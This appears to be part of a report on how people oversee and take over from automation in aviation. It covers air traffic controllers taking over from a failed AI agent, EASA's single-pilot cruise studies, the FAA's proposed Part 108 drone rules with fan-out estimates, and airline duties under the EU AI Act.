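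One aircraft in each pair has to climb 1,000 feet to separate the two. Its pilot needs 20 seconds to respond, and the climb takes 40 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute. The controller must therefore finish giving the three instructions within 180, 240 and 300 seconds.

The controller did not plan this traffic, so she first has to rebuild her picture of the sector. Looking at each of the 16 aircraft for 5 seconds takes 80 seconds. The AI agent has also put six of them on temporary headings or altitudes, and working out why takes her another 10 seconds each, for a total of 140 seconds. She then needs 30 seconds per conflict to choose a solution, send it and hear the pilot repeat it.

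| Situation | Picture complete | First instruction (limit 180 s) | Second instruction (limit 240 s) | Third instruction (limit 300 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She planned the traffic herself | 0 s | 30 s | 60 s | 90 s |
| An alarm sounds when the agent stops | 140 s | 170 s | 200 s | 230 s |
| No alarm, and she notices after 45 s | 185 s | 215 s, late | 245 s, late | 275 s |
| No alarm, but the display gives the agent's reasons | 125 s | 155 s | 185 s | 215 s |
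| An alarm sounds, but there are 22 aircraft, eight of them on temporary instructions | 190 s | 220 s, late | 250 s, late | 280 s |

When a controller gives an instruction late, two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. They may still be far from colliding, and TCAS remains as a last defence, but a controller who always had to rely on it would not be doing her job.

A good controller would probably deal with the most urgent pair of aircraft before examining the whole sector. This saves time, but if she tells an aircraft to climb to 35,000 feet without knowing that the agent has already sent another one there, she creates a new conflict. She has to understand at least part of the agent's plan before she can safely change it. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, a paper on designing such handovers, makes the same point and warns that taking over may take longer than handling the situation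 without automation from the start.

In this example, displaying the agent's reasons saves the controller 60 seconds, more than she loses by having no alarm. The provider can help her even more by making the agent ensure separation with every instruction, a safety standard that Hawk and Falcon failed to meet. The three conflicts would then not exist when the agent stopped, and she could rebuild her picture of the traffic before new aircraft required an urgent decision.

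### Does a lighter workload improve oversight?

One argument for giving agents control is that it frees the controller to supervise. A controller busy with routine instructions has less attention for unusual problems. The students in Griffiths's experiment did miss more conflicts when they were busier or more tired than usual, and Gaube and colleagues list heavy workload as a reason oversight may fail.

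A simulation with controllers also supports the argument. In 2012, NASA's Mercer and Prevôt had controllers manage five neighbouring sectors with four levels of conventional automation, from close to the operations of the time to almost fully automated control. Overall performance was best at the highest level. However, that measure includes all the time when the automation was working, which is when the lumberjack effect predicts good results. The NASA automation was also responsible for alerting controllers to exceptional circumstances, whereas the automation in the student experiment gave no warning when it failed.

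Differences in which work the automation removes may explain why the findings conflict. Accepting aircraft into a sector and handing them over takes time but little planning, so automating it should free attention with little downside. Deciding how to separate aircraft also takes effort, but it is how a controller learns where each aircraft is going and why. If an agent takes over those decisions, the controller's workload falls, but her understanding of the traffic may also get worse.

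Some researchers have tried to prevent this by returning work to the controller. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a simulator that reduces automation when a controller's vigilance drops. She then has to accept aircraft into the sector and deal with predicted short-term conflicts herself. The system also uses an eye-tracker to highlight aircraft she has not looked at recently. Returning work to an inattentive controller is sensible in calm traffic, but it would be dangerous when several conflicts are already developing.

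Controllers also need regular practice. Procter and Rouncefield report that UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to remain qualified. If an air navigation service provider counted hours spent watching an agent, its controllers could meet the requirement and still lose the skills it is meant to protect. The required hours should be spent controlling traffic by hand, with separate simulator practice in taking over from a failed agent.

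Air navigation service providers may also not keep controllers' workload light, since Procter and Rouncefield expect them to use agents partly to handle growing traffic. In the takeover example, the controller had just enough time after an alarm to take over with 16 aircraft but too little with 22, although she would have had almost nothing to do in either case while the agent was working. A provider should therefore limit the traffic in a sector to what its controllers can take over, even if the agent could manage more.

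## One pilot at the controls: a proposed duty tested before it was allowed

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed *extended minimum-crew operations* (eMCO), in which both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off, climb, approach and landing, but one would fly the cruise alone while the other rested. The resting pilot might be asleep when needed to take over, whereas a controller who takes over from a failed AI agent is already awake and at her workstation. *Single-pilot operations* (SiPO) would go further, with only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

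EASA had eMCO studied before allowing it. The simulator tests used the conventional automation of existing Airbus cockpits, not learned systems.

### What the pilots would have to do

European rules require two pilots on all jet airliners, but one can already be alone in charge for short periods. Under *controlled rest*, a pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes and then needs 20 minutes to recover before taking control. On the longest flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so two can fly while the others sleep. With eMCO, two pilots could take turns, each flying alone for two to two and a half hours.

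The solo period could begin only with the autopilot engaged, no serious failures, and no difficult weather or airspace ahead. If any of these conditions changed, the pilot flying would have to wake the other pilot and keep the aircraft safe until help arrived. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and take over. If the pilot flying collapsed, something else would have to alert the resting pilot.

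### How the researchers tested it

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) led the study, with the German Aerospace Center (DLR) among its partners. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) is the main report on eMCO. It goes through a list of situations that two-pilot crews handle, from a radio call to an engine failure, and describes what would change with one pilot. It draws on earlier research, interviews with industry, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) covers single-pilot operations separately.

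In one experiment in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit as if to rest, and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, recovered and then became critically ill. In the other, one hydraulic system failed about ten minutes after the captain left, and a second failed as the captain sat down again.

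The hydraulic failures were demanding. The pilots flying rated their mental workload before the captain was back on duty at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario. But individual ratings ranged from 0 to 10, and all nine pilots switched off the correct pumps. The returning captains rated their awareness of the situation higher than the pilots flying rated theirs. Several credited the A350's status displays and said the failures would have been much harder to handle in an older aircraft.

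The results are encouraging, but the captains had waited in a briefing room or coffee bar instead of sleeping, and the researchers controlled when they returned.

The other experiment involved real sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6*, had five crews arrive at an A320 simulator at three in the morning. This time the captain flew and the first officer slept in the cockpit. For three crews, the rest ended early because their destination had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the rest period and had the same engine fire 40 minutes afterwards.

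The woken crews carried out the fire checklist as quickly as the others. But one of the three woken first officers did not consider himself fit to act, so his captain did the work alone. If that captain had been incapacitated, the only conscious pilot would have been one who thought himself unfit to act.

### A sleeping captain is still responsible

A captain stays responsible while someone else flies. This rule is reasonable when the captain is in the next seat, but harder to apply when the captain is asleep.

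In eight of the 18 runs in the A350 simulator, the pilot flying chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty. The crew later changed that choice in four of the eight. One pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. Others delayed the decision because they thought the captain should make it. After the hydraulic failures, one pilot kept flying towards Iceland while he waited, which took him further from the airports in Britain.

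The procedure also barred the returning captain from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes after the call. This was meant to allow for *sleep inertia*, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking. But the rule put the captain in a responsibility-authority double bind, because he was answerable for a decision he wasn't allowed to make. In six of the nine hydraulic runs and five of the nine medical runs, captains broke the rule by helping early.

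Several pilots wanted to judge for themselves when they were fit to resume work. That would give the captain authority again, but not necessarily the ability to use it well, because Zon and Roelen report that people misjudge their own sleep inertia, which can last up to 35 minutes. It would be better to agree on diversion airports before the rest and give the pilot flying explicit authority to choose among them. Niedermeier and Buch suggest this as a possible condition for letting that pilot divert alone. Airlines would then have to make clear that the pilot flying was also responsible for the choice.

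The pilot flying may also hesitate to wake the captain. In the medical scenario, five of the nine waited until a diversion was unavoidable. Pilots said waking a captain without good reason would be embarrassing. They also feared it might end the flight if a future schedule depended on the captain's rest.

### What the second pilot provides

Complete incapacitation is rare. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of up to 0.45 medical cases per million flight hours. At that rate, there would be about one case in every 900,000 solo periods of two and a half hours. Partial incapacitation may be much more common, but nobody reports it systematically.

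Aviation doctors accept this risk because a healthy colleague is normally present. *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) states that the usual method of assessing pilots' medical fitness assumes a second pilot reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000. With eMCO, a monitoring system and the autopilot would have to provide much of that protection during the cruise.

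A second pilot is hard to replace as a monitor of the first. A colleague can see that someone is sweating or making illogical inputs, and can ask a question. Even so, in a 1971 simulation of *subtle incapacitation*, in which a pilot seems able to work but is not thinking properly, the other pilot took 30 seconds to four minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. Cameras can measure drowsiness from a pilot's eyelids, but sunglasses or poor light may interfere. The researchers found no instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation.

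Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle symptoms, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Fatigue is a more ordinary problem. Four of the five crews in the sleep experiment reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start probably contributed, but long-haul crews also fly through the night. In the study's survey, which had about 6,300 usable responses, pilots mentioned fatigue more often than any other kind of incapacitation or impairment. The survey does not show how often pilots fall asleep, because airlines and pilots' unions distributed it and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

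Flying alone also removes *cross-checking*, in which each pilot looks for the other's mistakes. Seconds after the first hydraulic failure, one pilot in the A350 simulator accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another alert. Pilots in the experiment suggested software that recommends diversion airports as a second opinion. Such software might help, but it could also lead to the over-reliance that Zhang and colleagues found in their diversion study.

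Healthy pilots go slightly more than two hours on average between toilet breaks, and illness or menstruation can make the need urgent. If the pilot flying has to leave before the other is fully alert after sleeping, which would happen far more often than a heart attack, the aircraft has no fully fit pilot at the controls.

### A collapse during a fuel leak

Suppose a first officer is flying alone over the ocean while the captain sleeps. A tank starts leaking 100 kg of fuel a minute, and the first officer loses consciousness just as the alert appears. The aircraft has 1,100 kg more fuel than it needs to reach the nearest suitable airport, so somebody must isolate the leak within 11 minutes. The fuel figures are invented.

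The example allows the captain three minutes to wake and reach her seat, the same delay as in the hydraulic experiment. It allows another five minutes to read the displays, work out what the first officer has already done and isolate the leak. That may be too little time for someone who has just woken and has nobody to brief her.

| How someone discovers the collapse | Time to discover it | Time to wake and reach the seat | Time to understand and act | Total | Spare fuel |
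|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The captain is awake beside him | 1.5 min | None | 1 min | 2.5 min | 850 kg |
| The system calls her when he ignores the alert for 30 seconds | 0.5 min | 3 min | 5 min | 8.5 min | 250 kg |
| A monitor is as fast as an average colleague | 1.5 min | 3 min | 5 min | 9.5 min | 150 kg |
| A monitor is as fast as the slowest colleague | 4 min | 3 min | 5 min | 12 min | 100 kg short |
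| Cabin crew check every 15 minutes, average delay | 7.5 min | 3 min | 5 min | 15.5 min | 450 kg short |
| A monitor takes 90 seconds, and she obeys the 15-minute rule | 1.5 min | 3 min | 12 min | 16.5 min | 550 kg short |

The fuel leak makes the first officer's collapse easier to detect because it triggers an alert. A healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods in a quiet cruise, so inactivity is weak evidence of a collapse. An unanswered alert is much stronger evidence, and the system could use it to wake the captain. This would not work if the first officer were confused but still active. He might cancel the alert and then shut the wrong valve, and the monitor would register only that he was active.

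The 15-minute rule makes no sense when the other pilot is unconscious. It should apply only while a fit pilot is flying, and the procedure should list the simple actions the woken pilot must take immediately.

Some failures allow more time, and others allow almost none. Both hydraulic systems could fail in the A350 without disabling the autopilot, so the crew could wait before diverting, although at 480 knots the aircraft would cover 120 nautical miles in a 15-minute wait. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, recognise the danger and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Zon and Roelen assume that the aircraft would start its emergency descent automatically. Neither pilot could reliably provide that first response, so the manufacturer would have to be responsible for it.

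### EASA's conclusion

EASA published the results in June 2025. Within the limits of the research, it concluded that safety equivalent to two-pilot operations "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with the current cockpit design. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency had expected this and had already said the cockpit would need to change.

eMCO could still prove safe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their monitoring and support systems, so nobody could test whether those systems worked. But the experiments were also too small to show that eMCO is safe. Even if all nine crews had performed perfectly, the true failure rate could have been nearly 30 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

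EASA was right to put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot, because the second pilot's contribution is well understood and any replacement must be shown to do the same job.

EASA did not rule out new ways of operating in the longer term. It described a possible "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and detect incapacitation. In the meantime, the agency said its rulemaking would concentrate on introducing such technology in cockpits with two pilots. This order is sensible because airlines can find out how often a monitor misses a problem or raises a false alarm while a second pilot is still there to help. Testing with two pilots is even more important if the monitor uses machine learning, since its designers may not know in advance which faces, glasses or lighting conditions will cause errors.

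### The manufacturers and the pilots

As background to the proposal, EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* gives the manufacturers' argument that automation has made airliners more resilient and supports pilots better than before. Pilots would have more opportunities to sleep, and airlines could staff long flights with fewer of them. A European project described by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, also cites rising global demand for pilots.

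The A350 results give this case some support, since pilots working alone with a good autopilot and clear displays handled a serious failure. But manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that are cheaper to operate. Zon and Roelen found little economic benefit if the limits on pilots' working hours stay as they are. Extending those limits would probably save more, but a pilot would then feel the most pressure not to wake a colleague.

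Pilots' associations welcomed the result. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association considered the idea stalled for now. In a statement published in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots' representatives said the study validated their safety concerns and that safety must not give way to "commercial convenience".

The associations have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but their members also know what it is like to wake in the middle of a flight. Their main objections match the gaps the researchers found. The study supports their opposition to eMCO with today's cockpits, but it gives no reason to reject eMCO permanently.

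Simons and colleagues raise similar objections on medical grounds, and add that pilots over 60 could not qualify under EASA's existing limitations. Simons also worked on the EASA study, so their support is not independent confirmation.

### Could the aircraft land itself?

An emergency landing system could help if the resting pilot never reached the controls. Garmin Autoland, a conventional automated system for small aircraft, is designed to take over when the only pilot becomes incapacitated. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport, flies there, lands and stops on the runway.

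The passenger only has to press the button, fasten a seat belt, follow the instructions on the screens and leave the controls alone. This is a fair duty for an untrained person if someone explains the button before take-off. The same arrangement would be hard to use on an airliner, where a locked door separates passengers from the cockpit. Cabin crew would need a way in, or the system would have to detect the emergency itself, which brings back the problem of monitoring the pilot.

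Controllers have a less familiar task. Autoland announces by radio what it will do and sends an emergency signal, but it cannot follow spoken instructions. A controller still has to keep aircraft apart, but can do so only by moving the other aircraft. She can manage this if the announcement is early and clear and the aircraft does what was announced.

An airliner version would be least dependable if the pilot collapsed during a technical failure. Automatic landing needs working sensors and controls, and a sensor failure like the one on Air France 447 could disable it. Over an ocean, the aircraft might also have to fly for hours before it could land.

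Another option is to transfer command to someone on the ground. In SAFELAND, a European research project on single-pilot airliners described in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a ground operator would take control and become the pilot in command if the pilot was incapacitated. This gives the duty to a conscious person, but it requires a working data link.

Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was in Colorado in December 2025. The pilots were apparently conscious and left the system engaged. If so, the pilot in command was still responsible for the flight under US law. A conscious pilot can switch Autoland off, so leaving it on was a decision to delegate the flying. The pilot still had to watch the approach and take over if something went wrong. The manufacturer was responsible for whether the system could land the aircraft safely.

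Leaving the system engaged could have been the best decision, especially if the pilots doubted their own condition. But lack of oxygen, like sleep inertia, can impair a person's judgement without their realising it. If the pilots had been too impaired to supervise the system, the pilot in command would have kept the legal responsibility without being able to carry it out.

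## One supervisor for many uncrewed aircraft

A ground operator who takes command of an airliner after its pilot collapses oversees only that aircraft, but drone companies want one person on the ground to oversee many uncrewed aircraft. In the US, the FAA has proposed rules that would make the company primarily responsible for such flights. The rules are performance-based, so they would apply to both conventional and learned automation.

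### The Part 108 proposal

Under Part 107, the existing US rules for small drones, the individual pilot is responsible, even when flying for a company. DroneLife (2025) reported that a company wanting a waiver for all its operations had to get it in one person's name, and that person carried the liability.

In August 2025 the FAA (2025) and the Transportation Security Administration proposed a new Part 108 for drones flying beyond their pilot's view, known as beyond visual line of sight. It would replace case-by-case approvals for work such as parcel delivery, crop spraying and surveying. According to the law firm Pillsbury, drones would fly at or below 400 feet in areas approved by the FAA, and companies would need reliable communications and a procedure for when the link is lost. Low-risk operations would need a permit, while larger aircraft or fleets would need a certificate, which also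 requires a training programme and a safety management system.

Instead of certifying individual remote pilots, the FAA would make the company primarily responsible for ensuring that everyone involved in a flight is qualified, as Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* explains. The FAA sets out two positions for certified companies:

- The *operations supervisor* is responsible for the overall safety and security of the operation.
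- The *flight coordinator* oversees the automated flights. According to Commercial UAV News, this role replaces or supplements the remote pilot in command.

The FAA's reason is that drones already rely more on technology than on human intervention. In a passage quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), the agency adds that no responsible person is on board a drone to control the flight.

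Companies would also depend on automated data services, such as traffic management systems that share drones' planned routes. The FAA would certify the providers separately under a new Part 146, according to *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* by the drone industry association AUVSI.

The proposal leaves some duties unclear. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the FAA uses "operator" inconsistently, so a large company could not tell which of its departments had to meet which rule. The FAA would decide case by case whether a company may fly several drones at once, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Experts cited in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* thought one supervisor could oversee a fleet in some situations, but found the distinctions between those situations inconsistent.

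The FAA has not yet issued the final Part 108 rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that a White House office has been reviewing the final text since 10 July 2026, and that the FAA's legal deadline is 7 December. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the published proposal was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. If the final rule differs from the proposal, the changes will most likely be to the right-of-way and collision-avoidance requirements, on which the FAA took further comments in early 2026.

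### NASA's case for an accountable company

Digital Flight is a NASA concept in which software keeps aircraft apart, instead of pilots looking out of the window or controllers giving instructions. It could cover drones, air taxis and eventually any suitably equipped aircraft. In *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 1*, Lacher, Wing and colleagues (2025) asked who would be responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and to whom they would be accountable.

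They distinguish the authority and responsibility to act from accountability, which is the obligation to answer for an action or a failure to act. A company may delegate authority and responsibility to a fully automated system, but accountability has to stay with people, individually or as an organisation.

The apparent conflict with Pritchett, who said that a person cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome, is mostly about the meaning of "responsibility". Lacher and colleagues use the word to mean the job of carrying out a task, while Pritchett uses it to mean answering for the result. Both leave a human answerable when the software fails.

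In Digital Flight, accountability for separation would probably move from pilots and controllers to the company operating the aircraft. The company would answer to the regulator for choosing a competent data service, and the service would answer to the company. If the regulator approved such services, they would also answer to it directly.

Lacher and colleagues call accountability *explicit* when a law, policy or contract sets it out, and *implicit* when it rests on training, custom or colleagues' expectations. They argue that aviation can tolerate some ambiguity about implicit accountability because investigators can usually establish what went wrong and prevent a repeat. That confidence comes from a system in which people make the decisions. Investigators can ask a controller why she turned an aircraft, but they may find no understandable reason for a neural network's decision. Companies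 using learned software therefore need to put more of this accountability in writing, and record more data, than they would with human controllers.

The company also has to know what it is accountable for. For this, NASA proposes *Required Conflict Management Performance*, a measure of how well an operator's whole system avoids conflicts. A regulator would use it to decide whether the company may rely on automation alone to keep its aircraft separated from others, and how close they may come.

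In an invented example, two drones approach each other at a combined 60 m/s. One company's system starts an avoiding turn 2 seconds after detecting the other drone, and a second company's takes 10 seconds. The drones get 480 m closer in those extra 8 seconds, so the regulator could require that much more separation for the slower system.

This is a much better duty than "keep the aircraft safe", because an inspector can measure whether the company meets it. But the measurements must cover difficult operating conditions. A system may react in 2 seconds in every trial but take much longer when its data service is overloaded, which is also when it has the most aircraft to avoid.

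### What the manufacturer owes the operator

A committee of the standards organisation ASTM reached a similar conclusion in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control in the Age of Increasingly Autonomous*. Its contributors thought it logical for the company to stay accountable, because it buys, configures, maintains and operates the automation. Andrew Lacher and Anna Dietrich contributed to both this paper and NASA's, so the agreement is not independent support for NASA's view. Staff of the drone-delivery company Wing and the air-taxi developer Wisk also contributed to the ASTM paper, and both companies would benefit from rules letting one person supervise many aircraft.

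The ASTM paper is more specific about what the company needs in return. The company must be able to oversee the automation and guide it. It also needs some insight into how the software makes decisions and how changing its settings affects those decisions. The manufacturer has to define the limits of what its system can do.

ASTM compares the arrangement to aircraft maintenance, where an airline can pay another firm to overhaul an engine and still be accountable for the work. The comparison fits the legal arrangement but understates the practical problem. An airline can send an inspector to the workshop, check the paperwork and run the engine before it flies. A drone company may have no comparable way to check a manufacturer's update to the software that detects other aircraft.

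The committee also noticed that the pilot in command's legal power to depart from the rules in an emergency does not extend to the company as a whole. To address this, the company could define emergency actions in advance and have the regulator approve them. For example, a drone that loses an engine could have permission to land at the nearest clear site, even outside its approved area. This works only for emergencies that somebody foresaw. The committee also left open whether settings chosen in advance can amount to command of a flight.

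### Fan-out: estimating how many aircraft a person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle *fan-out*. The estimate uses two times. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long an aircraft can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the person needs to deal with it once it needs attention. The simplest formula is

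Fan-out = NT / IT + 1

While one aircraft runs unattended for its neglect time (NT), the supervisor can attend to NT / IT others, where IT is the interaction time each one needs. Adding the first aircraft gives the fan-out, the total number one person can supervise, as NT / IT + 1. Suppose a drone needs 12 seconds of attention in every ten minutes, or 2 per cent of the time. Its neglect time is 588 seconds, so the fan-out is 588 / 12 + 1 = 50 aircraft.

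Nobody should assign a supervisor 50 drones, because she would be busy every second, and the formula works only if the drones need help one after another. The formula also leaves out the time she needs to notice a request and remember what that drone was doing. In research on uncrewed aircraft, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell found that including such waiting times could lower the predicted capacity by as much as two-thirds.

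Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had also tested capacity directly, in an experiment published in 2007. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, the participants performed significantly worse and understood the situation less well. The results suggested that performance drops when a supervisor is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

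If that limit applied to the drones in the example, one person could supervise 35. The number 16 doesn't apply to parcel drones, because checking on them is a different job from redirecting missiles. The 70 per cent limit is more useful, though it too comes from simulated missions that kept people busy. A drone supervisor may instead have a long, quiet shift in which her attention drifts.

### Twenty drones, one at a time or all at once

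Suppose the company settles on 20 drones. They take up 40 per cent of the supervisor's time, which looks comfortable. If they need attention independently of one another, the chance that two or more need it at a given moment is

1 − 0.98²⁰ − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ = 1 − 0.668 − 0.272 = 0.060

The second term is the chance that no drone needs her, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. Two or more therefore need her at once about 6 per cent of the time, or 29 minutes in an eight-hour shift, and three or more only 0.7 per cent of the time. She can manage this if a drone can safely wait a minute.

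But drones in the same area share weather, maps, software and often a communications network. Suppose gusts are strong 1 per cent of the time, and each drone then has an 80 per cent chance of needing help. In calmer conditions the chance is only 1.2 per cent, so the average is still about 2 per cent.

The chance that two or more drones need help at once then falls from 6.0 to 3.4 per cent. But for nearly five minutes of an average shift, about 16 drones need the supervisor at the same time. When the drones were independent, the chance of even ten needing her at the same moment was less than two in a trillion. A company that tracked only the chance of two or more needing help, or the average workload, would miss this change and think her job had become easier.

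The supervisor takes 12 seconds per drone. Suppose each must have help within 60 seconds, and that a single command to land the whole fleet takes her 20 seconds to choose and send:

| Situation | Drones needing help | Time until she has dealt with all of them | Drones helped within 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated problems | 2 | 24 s | 2 |
| Gusts, 20 drones, one command each | 16 | 192 s | 5 |
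| Gusts, fleet limited to five, all affected | 5 | 60 s | 5 |
| Gusts, 20 drones, one command to land them all | 16 | 20 s | 16 |
| The shared link fails | 20 | She cannot reach them | 0 |

The same supervisor can therefore handle 50 drones by the fan-out formula, 35 by the workload limit, and five if gusts affect them all and she has to help them one by one. The company should limit the fleet to five unless it can change the task. The command to land every drone changes the task, provided they all have somewhere safe to land.

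More supervisors would not help when drones lose their link, because the drones then have to follow instructions that the company and the manufacturer chose earlier. Those instructions also need testing for a whole fleet, because "return to the launch site" may be safe for one drone, but 20 arriving together could collide or run out of battery while they wait. The supervisor on shift cannot reasonably answer for this outcome, since she has neither the information nor the means to change it.

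### Parcels and passengers

Drone-delivery companies already leave most of the flying to automation. Wing's drones fly their own delivery routes, and its remote pilots each oversee several at once. Amazon Prime Air told the FAA that its systems had detected crewed aircraft and manoeuvred to avoid them, according to AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking*. If a drone avoids other aircraft by itself, its supervisor does not have to decide within seconds how to avoid each one. She still has to recognise when the avoidance system has stopped working, which is a rarer and less practised task.

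Companies can also prevent conflicts before take-off by planning routes that do not cross at the same time. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing and the helicopter manufacturer Robinson disagree over this strategic approach and the alternative, resolving conflicts in flight. Planning ahead reduces the supervisor's work but cannot account for a helicopter that is not in the plan.

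Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, wants to carry passengers in an air taxi with no pilot on board. Its "multi-vehicle supervisors" would each oversee several aircraft from the ground. Part 108 would exclude flights carrying people, so Wisk needs a separate route to approval.

Passengers make the supervisor's job harder even if the automation is equally good. A delivery company can order a damaged drone to come down in an empty field and lose only a parcel. An air taxi has to reach a place where it can land safely and let people out, and a passenger may fall ill or panic while nothing is wrong with the aircraft. Helping a passenger can take minutes, and the supervisor cannot properly watch the other aircraft during that time, so another supervisor must be ready to take them over. The company should include those reserve staff in its ratio of supervisors to aircraft.

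### Answering for software the company cannot inspect

A drone company has far more authority than its flight coordinator. It chooses the aircraft and data services, limits the size of the fleet, decides what weather it will fly in and can ground every drone. It also has weeks to make these decisions. The company controlled most of what determined whether the coordinator could cope with the gusts.

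The company has less control over its suppliers' products. It may never see the source code or the data that trained a detection system. This alone doesn't make the duty impossible to meet, because airlines don't inspect every line of autopilot code either and rely on the manufacturer's testing and the regulator's approval. The company does need a way to tell from outside whether the product is working within its limits.

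Suppose a traffic service freezes and keeps showing positions that are 40 seconds old. A helicopter flying at 60 m/s has moved 2.4 km in that time, though the screen looks normal. The company can catch this by checking the time on every message and stopping launches when the data are more than a few seconds old. It can reasonably be held accountable for doing both, because neither requires it to understand the service's software.

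A helicopter missing from the data is harder to detect, because there is no late message to check. The company could compare the service with its own radio receivers or the drones' cameras, but several sources may miss the same aircraft. So the company also needs evidence from the provider about how often the service misses aircraft and under what conditions. If the service uses a learned detector, each software update can make that evidence out of date.

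The company should therefore have a contractual right to test an update before its drones use it, and to keep the previous version in the meantime. A large delivery company could probably negotiate this. A surveying firm with three drones might have to accept whatever the manufacturer sends. It would then be in a responsibility-authority double bind of its own, because it would answer to the FAA for a change it couldn't examine and could refuse only by grounding its fleet.

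Certifying data services separately, as proposed, would help such a firm because the FAA could examine a provider once for all its customers. AVweb reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

### A duty for pilots who cannot see the drone

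Part 108 would also newly require pilots of crewed aircraft to yield to drones in general (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*). Drones would still have to yield to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, are taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or are flying in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas.

Suppose a crop-spraying pilot without such a broadcasting device meets a delivery drone at 200 feet. She has to give way and has the authority to turn, but first she has to see a small drone against trees or fields while flying low and watching for power lines. If she cannot spot it in time, she cannot give way, however carefully she looks. The helicopter crew over the Potomac struggled to identify an airliner, which was much larger and had its lights on.

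The pilots' association AOPA therefore wants drones to detect and avoid all crewed aircraft, including those that don't broadcast their position. Some drone companies replied that such a broad requirement would be complex and have operational limits. Both points are fair. Portable devices that broadcast an aircraft's position would make detection much easier, and many commenters supported them. Until crewed aircraft carry them, the drone company is better placed than the pilot to prevent a collision, because it knows where its drone is and chose to fly it there.

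### Who can still act in flight

Moving responsibility to the company corrects a weakness in the existing rules. A remote pilot working under Part 107 may have little say over software, staffing or the number of flights, yet she is held responsible for failures. The company can fix problems in those areas, and it cannot avoid the consequences by dismissing one employee.

But during a flight, a company can act only through its staff and software. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry groups objected that Part 108 would in effect rule out direct manual control, leaving flight coordinators to give high-level commands through the automation. Suppose a coordinator can only tell a drone to hold, return or land. The drone is running low on battery above a school playground, and a helicopter is crossing its route back. Holding drains the battery, returning risks a collision, and landing puts the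 drone among children. An empty car park is 50 m away, but the coordinator has no command to send the drone there.

Manual control would solve this problem and might create others. If she needs two minutes to fly the drone to the car park by hand, about four of the other 19 will need attention in the meantime. She would also be using a skill she rarely practises, over a link that may have a delay. With a command that let her choose a landing point on a map, she could redirect the drone in perhaps ten seconds.

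The coordinator should be responsible only for using the commands available to her in the time she has. Whether those commands are enough should be the company's responsibility, as should having a second person ready when one drone needs all of the coordinator's attention. Since the FAA intends to judge multi-drone operations case by case, it could ask each company to prove in a trial that the commands are enough and that a second person is ready before it approves a ratio of drones to coordinators. The tests could include sudden gusts, a failed link and a drone over a playground.

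## The airline as deployer under European AI rules

European airlines are already responsible for their flights, as US drone companies would be under the Part 108 proposal. Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lists duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, but it does not apply directly to AI that works as a safety component of an aircraft. If an airline buys a learned system of this kind from a manufacturer, its duties have to come from aviation law, and the EU has not finished writing the part of that law that deals with AI.

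### How the AI Act reaches an aircraft

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs independent safety approval, or is such a product itself. Annex I divides the existing product laws into two sections. Products under Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, must meet the Act's high-risk rules directly. Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems, including civil aviation.

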